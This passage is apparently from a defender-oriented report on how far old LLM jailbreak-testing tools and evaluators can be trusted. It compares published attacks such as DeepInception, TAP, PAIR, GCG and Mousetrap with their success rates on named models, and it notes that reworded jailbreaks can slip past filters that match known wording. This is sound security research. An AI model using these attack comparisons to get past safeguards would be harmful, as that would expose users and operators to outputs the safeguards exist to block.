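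One text-matching evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it to describe content it was willing to produce. Another missed a successful attack because it searched for a name followed by a colon, and the model had left out the colon. One model-based evaluator scored a reply as a refusal because it contained one, even though it also contained the forbidden advice. Another marked a proper refusal as a failure because the chatbot hadn't offered users a way to report problems, a requirement that a second model had invented.

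Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9, and the current version is 0.17.1, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest to garak's users. The figures are more relevant to someone running a tool that its developers abandoned around 2024, because the tool's evaluators won't have changed since then.

### Evaluator error since 2024

Text matching can still give badly wrong results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks written in languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% when scored by a Qwen3 model with detailed instructions. The rates probably differ because keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no familiar refusal phrase, and replies that are garbled or in another language don't contain one. The 2.7%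 figure could also be wrong if the Qwen3 model reads those languages poorly.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give one of the fuller accounts of a recent evaluator. Their organisation, FAR.AI, has a model score each reply on whether it complies, whether it addresses the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contains. An attack counts as successful only if the reply passes all three tests. Compared with 600 human labels, the evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones, including 11.4% of those in cybersecurity and 33% of those in biology.

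FAR.AI's staff relabelled the replies on which they and the evaluator had disagreed. This corrected some human mistakes, but would not correct any that the evaluator also made. The labellers were experts in red teaming, not in biology or chemistry, so such shared mistakes are quite possible.

Even a false-alarm rate of 2.3% is a problem when a tool tries the same request many times and reports a success if any attempt works. After 50 failed attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 69% (1 − 0.977⁵⁰), if the errors are independent. Beyer and colleagues therefore want people to check these successes by hand. In a comparison of two attacks, Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking.

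Other evaluators mostly err by flagging safe replies as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio, compared an evaluator's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. The evaluator missed three of 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. An old evaluator could make this mistake more often as developers train models to explain their refusals.

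Published error rates need checking before anyone reuses them. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its evaluator. Both are percentages of all 270 replies in the sample, with 26 misses and 10 false alarms. The usual definitions divide misses by successful attacks only, and false alarms by failed attacks only. The paper's other figures imply that the evaluator missed about 13% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged about 13% of failed ones, which is more than three times the published false positive rate.

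Recent evaluators also give conflicting results. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that success rates from two newly released evaluators differed by about 30% for each of two models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular evaluators on more than five million replies and found gaps of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

Some practices have improved. Beyer and colleagues see researchers adopting stricter definitions of success, and several of the studies above checked their evaluator against human labels and published the result. The *AdversariaLLM* developers also released JudgeZoo, a package that reproduces 13 evaluators from earlier papers and warns users who depart from the original settings. But the change from 37% to 23.6% does not show progress, because the two figures come from different attacks, models and definitions of success, and the first is a worst case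 while the second is an average.

### Correcting a reported rate

If a defender knows how often the evaluator errs, a standard formula gives a better estimate of the true success rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator counts as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

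*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for the true success rate from the two sources of reported successes. The evaluator flags some real successes, which contribute sensitivity × true rate, and mistakenly flags some failures, which contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). The reported rate is the sum of the two, and solving for the true rate gives the formula.

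Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool reports a 10% success rate and its evaluator has a specificity of 0.98. If the evaluator's sensitivity is 0.63, the true rate is 0.08/0.61, or about 13%. In 1,000 attempts, about 131 would succeed, and the evaluator would catch 83 of those and add 17 false alarms. If the sensitivity is only 0.40, the true rate is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. The 0.63 assumes that the 37% figure refers to missed successes, which is uncertain.

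The table applies the formula to these invented evaluators and to three from the studies above, assuming each evaluator's error rates would stay the same in a new test.

| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if it reports 10% | True rate if it reports 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, moderate sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.98 | 13% | 62% |
| Invented, low sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.98 | 21% | 100% |
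| Timm and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.977 | 10% | 51% |
| *SARSteer* | 0.984 | 0.863 | below 0% | 31% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 0.87 | about 0.87 | below 0% | about 36% |

The FAR.AI evaluator misses nearly a quarter of successful attacks, but a reported success rate of 10% needs almost no correction because the false alarms roughly cancel out the misses. Similarly, in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, correcting for a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

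A true rate can't be below zero, so a negative answer means that the evaluator would have reported more than 10% from false alarms alone. Either chance produced the low figure or the error rates don't fit the new test. The formula fails this way most often when few attacks succeed, which is what a defender hopes to see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules and the evaluator wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false alarms.

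### Where the error rates come from

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and small samples give imprecise estimates of them. Suppose a defender reads 30 successful attacks and finds that the evaluator caught 19, a sensitivity of 0.63. The true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 0.45 to 0.80, so a reported attack success rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 10% to 19%, even if the specificity is exactly 0.98. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the formula becomes unstable when the sum of sensitivity and specificity is only slightly above 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

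The same paper points out that a defender can reuse an evaluator's error rates on a new model only if the evaluator behaves the same way on the new model as on the old one. That assumption is doubtful for an old tool, because its developers could have checked the evaluator only on the models available at the time. Beyer and colleagues found large differences between evaluators even across models that all derive from Mistral 7B. The defender therefore needs newly labeled outputs from the model under test.

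If the defender labels a larger share of flagged replies than of unflagged ones, the counts also need to be weighted to match the full log. Suppose a tool's evaluator flags 100 of 1,000 replies as successful attacks, and the defender reads 50 flagged replies and 50 unflagged ones. The defender finds 42 real successes among the flagged replies and two among the others. Each flagged reply in the sample represents two in the log, and each unflagged reply represents 18, so the log contains about 84 successes that the evaluator caught and 36 that it missed. That gives a sensitivity of 70% and a true success rate of 12%. Without the weighting, sensitivity would appear to be 95% (42 of 44).

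FAR.AI's sample has a version of this problem. For the two models that were easier to attack, the staff chose equal numbers of replies that the evaluator had marked as jailbroken and not jailbroken. The resulting error rates may not hold for a full log, so the FAR.AI row in the table is only a rough guide.

The formula doesn't help when the reported rate is 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an evaluator for AI agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of known types of defect. The paper concludes that, without human labels, a 0% rate from such an evaluator can't put any limit on the true rate. An evaluator with a 20% chance of catching each successful attack would miss ten out of ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). One that could never recognise that type of success, as with the word spelled backwards in the "heron" test, would report 0% every time.

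Defenders tend to read only the replies that a tool flags, which can reveal false alarms but not misses. With an old evaluator, they should read many of the unflagged replies too. In the example above, finding two successes in 50 unflagged replies is consistent with about four to more than 120 successes in all 900 unflagged replies, so the defender would need to read several hundred to get a useful estimate.

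## Whether old attacks still find weaknesses in new models

Even if an old tool reaches its target and scores every reply correctly, its attacks may no longer work. A success rate of 0% could mean that a chatbot is well protected, or only that its developer has defended it against the prompts in the tool. Researchers who rerun published attacks find that fixed prompts usually succeed less often on newer models. The decline is uneven, though, and some attacks still succeed against models released a year or more later.

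### Why attacks lose force

Once people publish a jailbreak, model developers can train against it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in common jailbreaks, such as role play or a long list of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden inside. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

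When an attack tool and a model's training data draw on the same public material, the tool tests the model on something close to what it was trained on. The researchers avoided this problem by measuring success on two other collections of attacks.

A developer can also add a filter that recognises the wording of known prompts. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks shared online against three versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the largest communities worked about equally well on the first two versions but lost their effect on the third, from November 2023. That version refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question was placed inside one of these prompts. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. A safeguard that assessed the harm in each request would have allowed the sum, so this one was probably reacting to the jailbreak text around it.

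Attackers respond by changing their prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and found that it became less accurate over the next nine months. An unmaintained attack set has the same problem, because its prompts predate the ones attackers now use.

An old set of attacks also can't test functions that didn't exist when its developers wrote it. A collection of chatbot jailbreaks from early 2023 is unlikely to include a poisoned email, since few chatbots could read or send email at the time. Newer tests can have similar gaps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) leaves out tool use, images and conversations of more than one turn. A model that passed this test could still be easy to attack through any of these.

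According to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), computer security researchers tested intrusion detectors on datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. The paper also hypothesizes that a model could improve on a benchmark by learning its format, without seeing the specific tests. If so, writing new prompts in an old format would not fully restore a test's value.

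To slow this process, Maple and colleagues keep their prompts secret and show them only to approved auditors and researchers. They point out that developers can train models on public prompts and tune them to satisfy a public evaluator, which raises scores without making the models safer. An open-source attack tool can't keep its prompts secret because anyone who runs it can read them.

### Why some attacks last

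Training a model to resist one prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place, so similar attacks can still work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), a study of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, predicts that the broad types of attack it used, such as ciphers and adversarial prefixes, will recur.

The MLCommons results give this prediction some support. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then wrapped in known types of jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. Attacks using role play, one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak, or templates had the highest average success rate, at 35.7%, followed by structured formats at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording all had rates between 12% and 15%.

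These figures are rough. In a sample that people had labelled, the evaluator wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies. It flagged only 18.7% of all replies to the attacks, so the two samples must differ substantially, and the error rate from the labelled sample cannot be used to correct the attack results.

Old attacks also keep working because people still use small and old models. For the three smallest models in the MLCommons test, the share of unsafe replies rose by about 21 percentage points under attack. The average rise across all eight models was 7.6 points, which implies that the share fell slightly, on average, for the five larger ones. The effects of size and age are hard to separate here because one of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, also belongs to an older generation.

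Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The evaluator may also have failed to understand disguised replies. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

A model can also lose its safeguards after release. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this changes the internal settings that make it refuse harmful requests. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues whose title gives its conclusion: *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* If a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of helpful customer-service replies, a jailbreak that the original developer had blocked could start working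 again. The developer's test results therefore don't cover the fine-tuned version.

Some attacks become more effective as models become more capable. A model that can't decode a disguised request gives a harmless answer, whatever its safety training. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks better than large ones because the small models couldn't follow the instructions. A more capable model can follow them, and will be vulnerable unless its safety training covers the disguise. A defender who deletes every attack that has never succeeded could therefore remove one that would work on the next model.

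### Thirty published attacks rebuilt

Rerunning many old attacks is slow because each has its own code, settings and evaluator. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, automated most of this work.

The system uses three AI agents to rebuild each attack. The first reads the paper and any published code, then writes a detailed plan of the attack. The second turns the plan into a program that runs in a shared framework, and the third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends it back for corrections. The system then runs the rebuilt attack on a model used in the original paper, with the same settings where possible, and compares the success rates. If the rebuilt attack's rate is more than 10 percentage points lower, another agent looks for the cause and tries one repair. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

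The researchers rebuilt 30 attacks, eight of them from only the text of the original papers. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the originals. That average makes the match look closer than it was, because high and low results cancelled out. The typical gap was nearly six points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 above.

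The repair step also raised the average, because it applied only to attacks that fell short. It cut the mean shortfall on six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which would add about 1.7 points to the average for all 30. Agreement with the original papers doesn't show that their rates were right. Fang and colleagues used each paper's own definition of success and, where they could, its evaluator, so they would have repeated many of its scoring errors.

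For five of the attacks, the researchers compared versions built with and without the original published code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. An old attack that seems weaker against new models may therefore just have been poorly reimplemented.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and GPT-4o as the evaluator. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1, so OpenAI's newer models resisted the attacks better. The lowest rate was 9.1%, on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. But the attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which also dates from 2025. The developer and type of model seem to matter at least as much as the release date.

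The paper doesn't analyse the results by the age of the attack. The table below compares the attacks' publication dates with the results on newer models that the paper highlights.

| Attack | Kind | First published | Rebuilt attack on a model from the original paper | Same attack on a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Fictional scene | November 2023 | 42% (GPT-4) | 0% (GPT-5.1) |
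| TAP | Repeated rewriting by a model | December 2023 | 86% (GPT-4o) | 0% (GPT-5.1) |
| AIR | Structured document | October 2024 | 100% (GPT-4o) | 78% (GPT-5.1) |
| Mousetrap | Disguised wording | February 2025 | 87.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| AIM | Disguised wording | June 2025 | 88% (GPT-4) | 0% (GPT-5.1) |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | Disguised wording | October 2025 | 90.6% (GPT-4o) | 94% (GPT-5.1), 0% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
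| RTS-Attack | Request framed as a report | October 2025 | 92% (GPT-4o) | 51.1% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| EquaCode | Equations and code | December 2025 | 96% (GPT-4o) | 2% (GPT-OSS-120B) |

An attack's age is a poor guide to whether it will work on a particular model. The two attacks from 2023 did fail completely against GPT-5.1, and one of the newest had the highest success rate. But AIM also failed, though it was only a few months old when OpenAI released the model, and the older AIR worked 78% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap did better than three attacks published at least eight months later.

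These eight attacks can't show how quickly attacks in general become less effective, because Fang and colleagues chose them mostly for their extreme results. The last two columns also come from different tests, in some cases with different requests and evaluators. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the results don't cover the current generation.

GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest example of what an old set of attacks can miss. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it, and the average success rate was 9.1%. Without Mousetrap and RTS-Attack, the average would fall to about 5%. Both came out in 2025, so a tool whose developers stopped work at the end of 2024 would include neither.

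### The same attacks on successive models

Few studies rerun the same attacks on successive versions of a model, and most of these cover OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one became less successful, and human-written prompts and most disguised ones largely stopped working. Results on GPT-4 were more stable, possibly because OpenAI changed that model less. At the time of the study, the name "GPT-4" still referred to a version from June 2023.

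The exception on GPT-3.5 was PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) similarly reports that fixed, human-written prompts did worse as OpenAI updated GPT-3.5, while the success rate of a method that writes new prompts for each version stayed above 80%.

The 80% figure may depend heavily on how success was judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rewriting method of this kind on Qwen3-8B and found a success rate of 100% with keyword matching, but 4% when a larger Qwen3 model judged the replies.

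Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against an attacker who adapts to them, so tests with fixed attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. But adapting doesn't guarantee success. In tests by Fang and colleagues, TAP, which adjusts its prompts to the target's replies, scored 0% against GPT-5.1. Attacks of this type averaged 26.8% on that model, compared with 50.9% for attacks that try many random variations.

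Newer versions of a model aren't always safer. *Robustness Over Time*, a 2023 paper later extended to newer models, found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the January 2024 version. The ranking of GPT-4 versions depended on the attack. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o did better than earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of models, running 11 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates fell on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. The researchers wrote 660 attack prompts in advance, using Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini wherever an attack needed a model to work on. Even PAIR, which normally adapts to its target, therefore ran as fixed prompts. The study is good evidence that stored prompts work less well on newer models, but weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

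A newer model from one developer can be more vulnerable than an older model from another. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods from 2023 and 2024 on two older models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and on Qwen3-8B, from 2025. With the larger Qwen3 model as evaluator, the average success rate was 10% on Llama 2, 47% on Vicuna and 23% on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was thus more vulnerable than Llama 2, even though Alibaba had had more time to train against these methods. DeepInception, which failed completely against GPT-5.1, succeeded on half of the requests to Qwen3-8B by the same evaluator's count. But another evaluator in the study, a fine-tuned classifier, counted none of those attempts as successes, so the contrast with GPT-5.1 may be due to the scoring.

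Two studies from 2026 compare recent commercial models. In one, Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests in the same subject area. They found ten for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. They found none in any area on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) is less reassuring about the same two models. It used an automated attacker and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable" under sustained attack. Fable 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8, but most of that gain disappeared in the minor update to Fable 5.1. The weak areas also changed from one version to the next.

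The two studies can both be right, because a model may have no universal jailbreak and still be vulnerable to an attack written for one request. Stored prompts are more like universal jailbreaks, since people write them once and reuse them. An old tool could therefore report a 0% attack success rate on a model that an automated attacker can still break.

Successive editions of a benchmark shouldn't be treated as reruns of the same test. In an earlier MLCommons test, attacks reduced the share of safe replies by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller drop isn't direct evidence of safer models, since the models, requests, attacks and evaluator all changed between the two.

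### What a clean result shows

A clean result means no attack in the set succeeded. The more reliably the set exposes vulnerable systems, the more reassuring that result is.

Suppose a defender thinks a chatbot has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, and the tool never reports a false success. Out of 100 such chatbots, 50 would be vulnerable. A current attack set that catches 80% of vulnerable chatbots would find 40 of them. It would give a clean result to the other 10 and to the 50 that are not vulnerable. A chatbot with a clean result would then have a 10/60, or about 17%, chance of being vulnerable.

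Suppose 50 of 100 models have a weakness, and an old attack set catches only 10% of those 50. It would find five and miss 45. A model with a clean result would still have a 45/95, or about 47%, chance of being weak, compared with 50% before the test, so the defender would have learned very little.

For any starting probability p and catch rate c, the chance that the system is still vulnerable after a clean result is:

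p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

| Chance of a weakness before the test | After a clean result, set catches 80% | Set catches 50% | Set catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% | 89% |

The starting probability that a system is vulnerable depends on what counts as vulnerable. If it's enough that a determined attacker could eventually break the system, the study of Anthropic's models suggests that the probability is close to 100%, and it would hardly change even if every attack in a set failed. A defender will learn more by asking a narrower question, such as whether someone could break the system in an afternoon with public tools.

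The catch rates in the table are invented, and nobody seems to have measured real ones for abandoned tools. A defender could roughly estimate an old tool's rate by running it on chatbots with known faults. If it found a fault in one of ten chatbots, the best estimate would be 10%, but with so few chatbots the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

How often a tool catches vulnerable systems depends on the variety of its attacks as well as its age. Half of the 30 attacks in the Jailbreak Foundry study never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, so a tester who picked one at random would have had a 50% chance of finding no weakness. With three different attacks picked at random, the chance would have been 11% (15/30 × 14/29 × 13/28). An old tool with many kinds of attack might therefore catch more vulnerable systems than a new tool with one kind, though the attacks in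 an old tool aren't a random selection.

Whether an old attack finds a weakness also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single attempt, but when they sent each request 100 times, a Qwen3 evaluator judged at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

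When an old jailbreak fails, a defender can put a harmless question, such as 1 + 1, inside it to check whether a filter is only recognising the old wording. If the chatbot refuses to answer, it is probably reacting to the jailbreak's wording, and a reworded version might get through. If it answers the harmless question but refuses the harmful one, the original result is more reassuring.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If the tool never reports a false success, one success raises the chance of a weakness from 50% to 100%. Real evaluators make mistakes, so someone has to read the reply to confirm that the attack worked. A confirmed success proves that the system has a fault, however old the attack is.

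When an old attack succeeds, it is in some ways worse news than when a new one does. The prompt may have been public for years, so an attacker needs no skill to find it, and the chatbot's developer had plenty of time to deal with it. A developer who missed a well-known attack may have missed others, though the success doesn't show how many other faults there are.

### Attackers who reuse old prompts

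Many real attackers also use old prompts, so an old attack set might be a realistic test. People share jailbreaks on sites such as Discord and FlowGPT, where *Do Anything Now* collected some of its prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* also found that real attacks change slowly. Its detector's error rates stayed fairly low over nine months, and it could keep up by retraining on its own labels. If most attackers had been inventing new methods, the detector would probably have failed much sooner.

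If a chatbot withstands a set of old prompts, that is therefore some evidence that it can resist casual attackers. But the old prompts that attackers use today also include those published since the tool's developers stopped work. For example, a tool abandoned in 2024 doesn't contain Mousetrap, which is an old attack to someone targeting a chatbot in late 2026.

Attackers also tend to keep the prompts that work and drop the rest. Most of the shared prompts no longer worked on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but three from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Anyone who learned about those three had little reason to try the others. An attack set that included the failed prompts but not those three would have made the model look much safer than it was.

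Even if most attackers use only prompts from the old set, the rest can do harm. Suppose 1,000 people try to jailbreak a company's chatbot in a month. If 900 of them use prompts that failed in tests with the old tool, they will probably fail. If the other 100 use other attacks and 5% of them succeed, the company can expect five successful attacks a month. That might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a rude reply, but not if the chatbot can send out customer records.

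## What an unmaintained tool can still be used for

A success rate from an unmaintained tool is poor evidence that a chatbot is safe. The tool may still be useful for five narrower jobs, some of which don't require it to run.

| Use | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that known faults haven't returned | Attacks that once worked on this application | Keeping the connector working |
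| Comparing successive versions of a model | The same attacks, evaluator and settings each time | Loss of sensitivity as models improve |
| Supplying attacks for a current tool | Readable code or a clear paper, and a licence that allows copying | Rewriting and testing each attack |
| Teaching, or a design to copy | Code short enough to read in full | Correcting outdated habits |
| Starting a fork | Someone with time to maintain it | All the upkeep the first owner gave up |

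### Old faults and fixed yardsticks

An unmaintained tool can still be used for regression testing, which requires only attacks that once worked against the same application. Suppose a team logged 12 successful attacks in 2024 and has since fixed the fault behind each one. Sending each attack five times takes 60 conversations, while a full scan can take thousands. If one fault has returned and its attack now works 30% of the time, five attempts have an 83% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.7⁵).

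The team may not need the tool for this, because they can copy the 12 prompts into a maintained testing package and stop repairing the old connector.

An unmaintained tool can also be used to compare successive versions of a model. The team has to keep the attacks, settings, package versions and evaluator unchanged. The evaluator therefore needs to be something the team can store, such as a text rule or a downloaded model, because the provider of a hosted evaluator may change or withdraw it.

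A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for comparing versions of a chatbot as the chatbot improves. Suppose that 60 of 200 attacks succeed against the first version, 24 against the second, two against the third and none against the fourth. The set clearly separates the first three versions, but the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. From then on, the set can reveal only a large decline in the chatbot's resistance to these attacks.

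Ratings that compare the target with other models also go out of date as those models age. The scanner garak measures how many standard deviations a target's pass rate is above or below the average for a group of reference models. garak's *Calibration* explains that old models are easy to outperform, but that runs are hard to compare if the group changes often.

An unmaintained copy of garak would keep comparing chatbots with its old reference models. Suppose a chatbot resists 80% of attacks, and the old models average 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chatbot scores +1.5, meaning 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which garak's developers class as much better than average. The same chatbot would score −1.5, or much worse than average, against newer models that average 92% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Anyone using an old tool to measure a chatbot should therefore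 record the percentage of attacks resisted and ignore the rating.

### Moving an attack into a maintained tool

A developer moves an attack by rebuilding it in a maintained tool, where it can use the tool's connectors, evaluators and reports. garak's developers have done this with many published attacks, and their contributor guide shows how much work it takes.

According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, a new attack module has to differ from those garak already has, and a research article or an experiment has to show that it gets output from at least one model that the existing modules don't. It also needs at least 30 or so varied prompts. The developers are selective because each module takes time to review and maintain, and adds to the cost of every scan that includes it.

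Thirty prompts is still a small sample. If all 30 fail, the true success rate could be nearly 10%.

The contributor must first separate the technique from the harmful request. An old prompt may combine a role play with a specific request, and the request may go out of date before the role play does. For this reason, garak's developers name modules after the technique. They have also added a type of module that applies one technique to many kinds of request, and the user selects those kinds at the start of a run.

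The contributor then writes the code, names an evaluator and links to the source, preferably a paper, otherwise a blog or social media post. To check that the module runs, the contributor can first test it with garak's blank target and an evaluator that passes everything. The next test uses a real model, and the guide suggests Llama 2 7B because it is hard to get unwanted output from it. The project's automated tests must also pass before the developers accept the code.

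A module can pass all these tests and still be weaker than the original attack. To find out, someone has to run it on a model from the original paper and compare the success rates, as Fang and colleagues did in Jailbreak Foundry.

garak's version of a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion shows what a move can lose. The original combined a prompt template with a short string of text, which a program improved by random search, and it reused strings found on one model against others. According to garak's documentation, its module has a paraphrase of the template and a small set of stored strings, and performs no search. An adaptive attack has become a static one. If it fails against a new model, the original might still succeed.

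garak offers both forms of some other attacks. In NVIDIA's list of modules, stored prompts from GCG, TAP and AutoDAN are part of the default scan, while the versions that search for new prompts are off unless the user selects them. This limits the protection that garak gives llm-attacks against abandonment. The search method is there, but a user who runs the default scan gets only strings that somebody generated earlier.

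garak's default scan can also leave out many of the original tool's attacks. PromptInject is a framework from 2022 that hides commands inside innocent requests. garak includes a subset of its attacks and runs only some of those by default, because even the subset generates thousands of requests. A researcher who wants to compare new results with those in the PromptInject paper would need the full versions.

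Attacks moved into another tool also need maintenance. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists a fix for an error in running garak's version of PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts. Users of an abandoned copy would have had to find and fix that error themselves.

### Thirteen attacks in one package

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 13 published jailbreak methods in one package, *AISafetyLab*, which also includes 16 defences and seven evaluators.

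The package divides an attack into shared steps: loading the model and data, altering the prompt, selecting the most promising versions and using feedback to improve them. Developers can change one step without rewriting the rest. One connector supports open models that work with Hugging Face's software, and another supports services that use OpenAI's interface format. The package also accounts for differences in how models split text into tokens, which can distort GCG's results. Its version of the attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion keeps the random search, which garak's version lacks.

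Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on Vicuna 7B, an open model with weak safety training, using 50 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate for four of the 13 methods, first without a defence and then with two of the defences.

| Attack | No defence | Filter for unreadable text | Model that checks the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| GCG | 82% | 2% | 0% |
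| DeepInception | 70% | 70% | 42% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 24% |

A team that has time to move only a few attacks can use these results to choose them. A set of attacks that different defences stop is more informative than a set of the strongest ones. Choosing by success rate would favour GCG over PAIR, but a simple filter stops GCG almost completely and has no effect on PAIR.

The DeepInception row also shows that moving an attack doesn't solve the problem of scoring it. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the replies counted as successes against some defences were harmless fictional stories or repetitions of the question. Vicuna is old and easy to attack, so the table shows that the rebuilt attacks function, but not that they would work on a current model.

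The researchers promised in February 2025 to keep maintaining the package. Because that promise is dated, a prospective user should check for recent changes to the code. Collecting 13 attacks in one place saves work while someone maintains them, but if the maintainers leave, all 13 become unmaintained at once.

### A design to copy or teach from

A small abandoned tool can be a good teaching example because a student can read all of it. LLMFuzzer has separate parts for reaching the target, sending attacks and judging replies. Its MIT licence lets anyone copy the code, provided they keep the copyright notice. Students can run it on a practice chatbot, where a wrong result does no harm.

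Starlog's article *LLMFuzzer* recommends the tool mainly as a starting point for people building their own. The article is a weak source, since it attributes garak to Microsoft and its sample code doesn't match the project's instructions, but the advice is reasonable. An instructor using the tool in class would need to point out habits students shouldn't copy, such as keeping a live session cookie in a plain settings file.

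### What the LLM Guard fork repaired

The most ambitious use of an abandoned project is to fork it. Protect AI archived the guardrail library LLM Guard in July 2026. A fork called LLM Guard Rails is available on PyPI as llm-guardrails-maintained.

The fork's maintainer lists fixes for two published security holes in supporting packages and for three bugs in the checks for personal data, prompt injection and malicious links. The fork also runs on Python 3.13 and 3.14, while Cankurt reports that the original requires a version older than 3.13. The main new feature is a check for attacks on AI agents, with more than ten built-in patterns.

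These repairs keep the software running but do little to help it recognise new attacks. LLM Guard detects prompt injections with trained models, which Protect AI hosts on its Hugging Face account but no longer maintains. The fork's list of improvements includes no retrained models, so it probably still uses the old ones. If Protect AI deleted them, new installations could fail. The fork can load a saved copy of the models, so its users would be wise to make one.

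One person appears to maintain the fork. The PyPI account behind *llm guardrails maintained* belongs to an individual and has no other packages, and the code is in a personal GitHub repository. The maintainer says the fork is updated more often than the original, which is an easy standard to meet because the original's last release was in May 2025.

The fork was active in the first half of 2026. Version 0.3.18 was on PyPI by 23 June, before Protect AI archived the original, and one of the security holes it fixes has a 2026 CVE number. It is unclear whether the maintainer has continued since June, so the latest release date is worth checking before using the fork.

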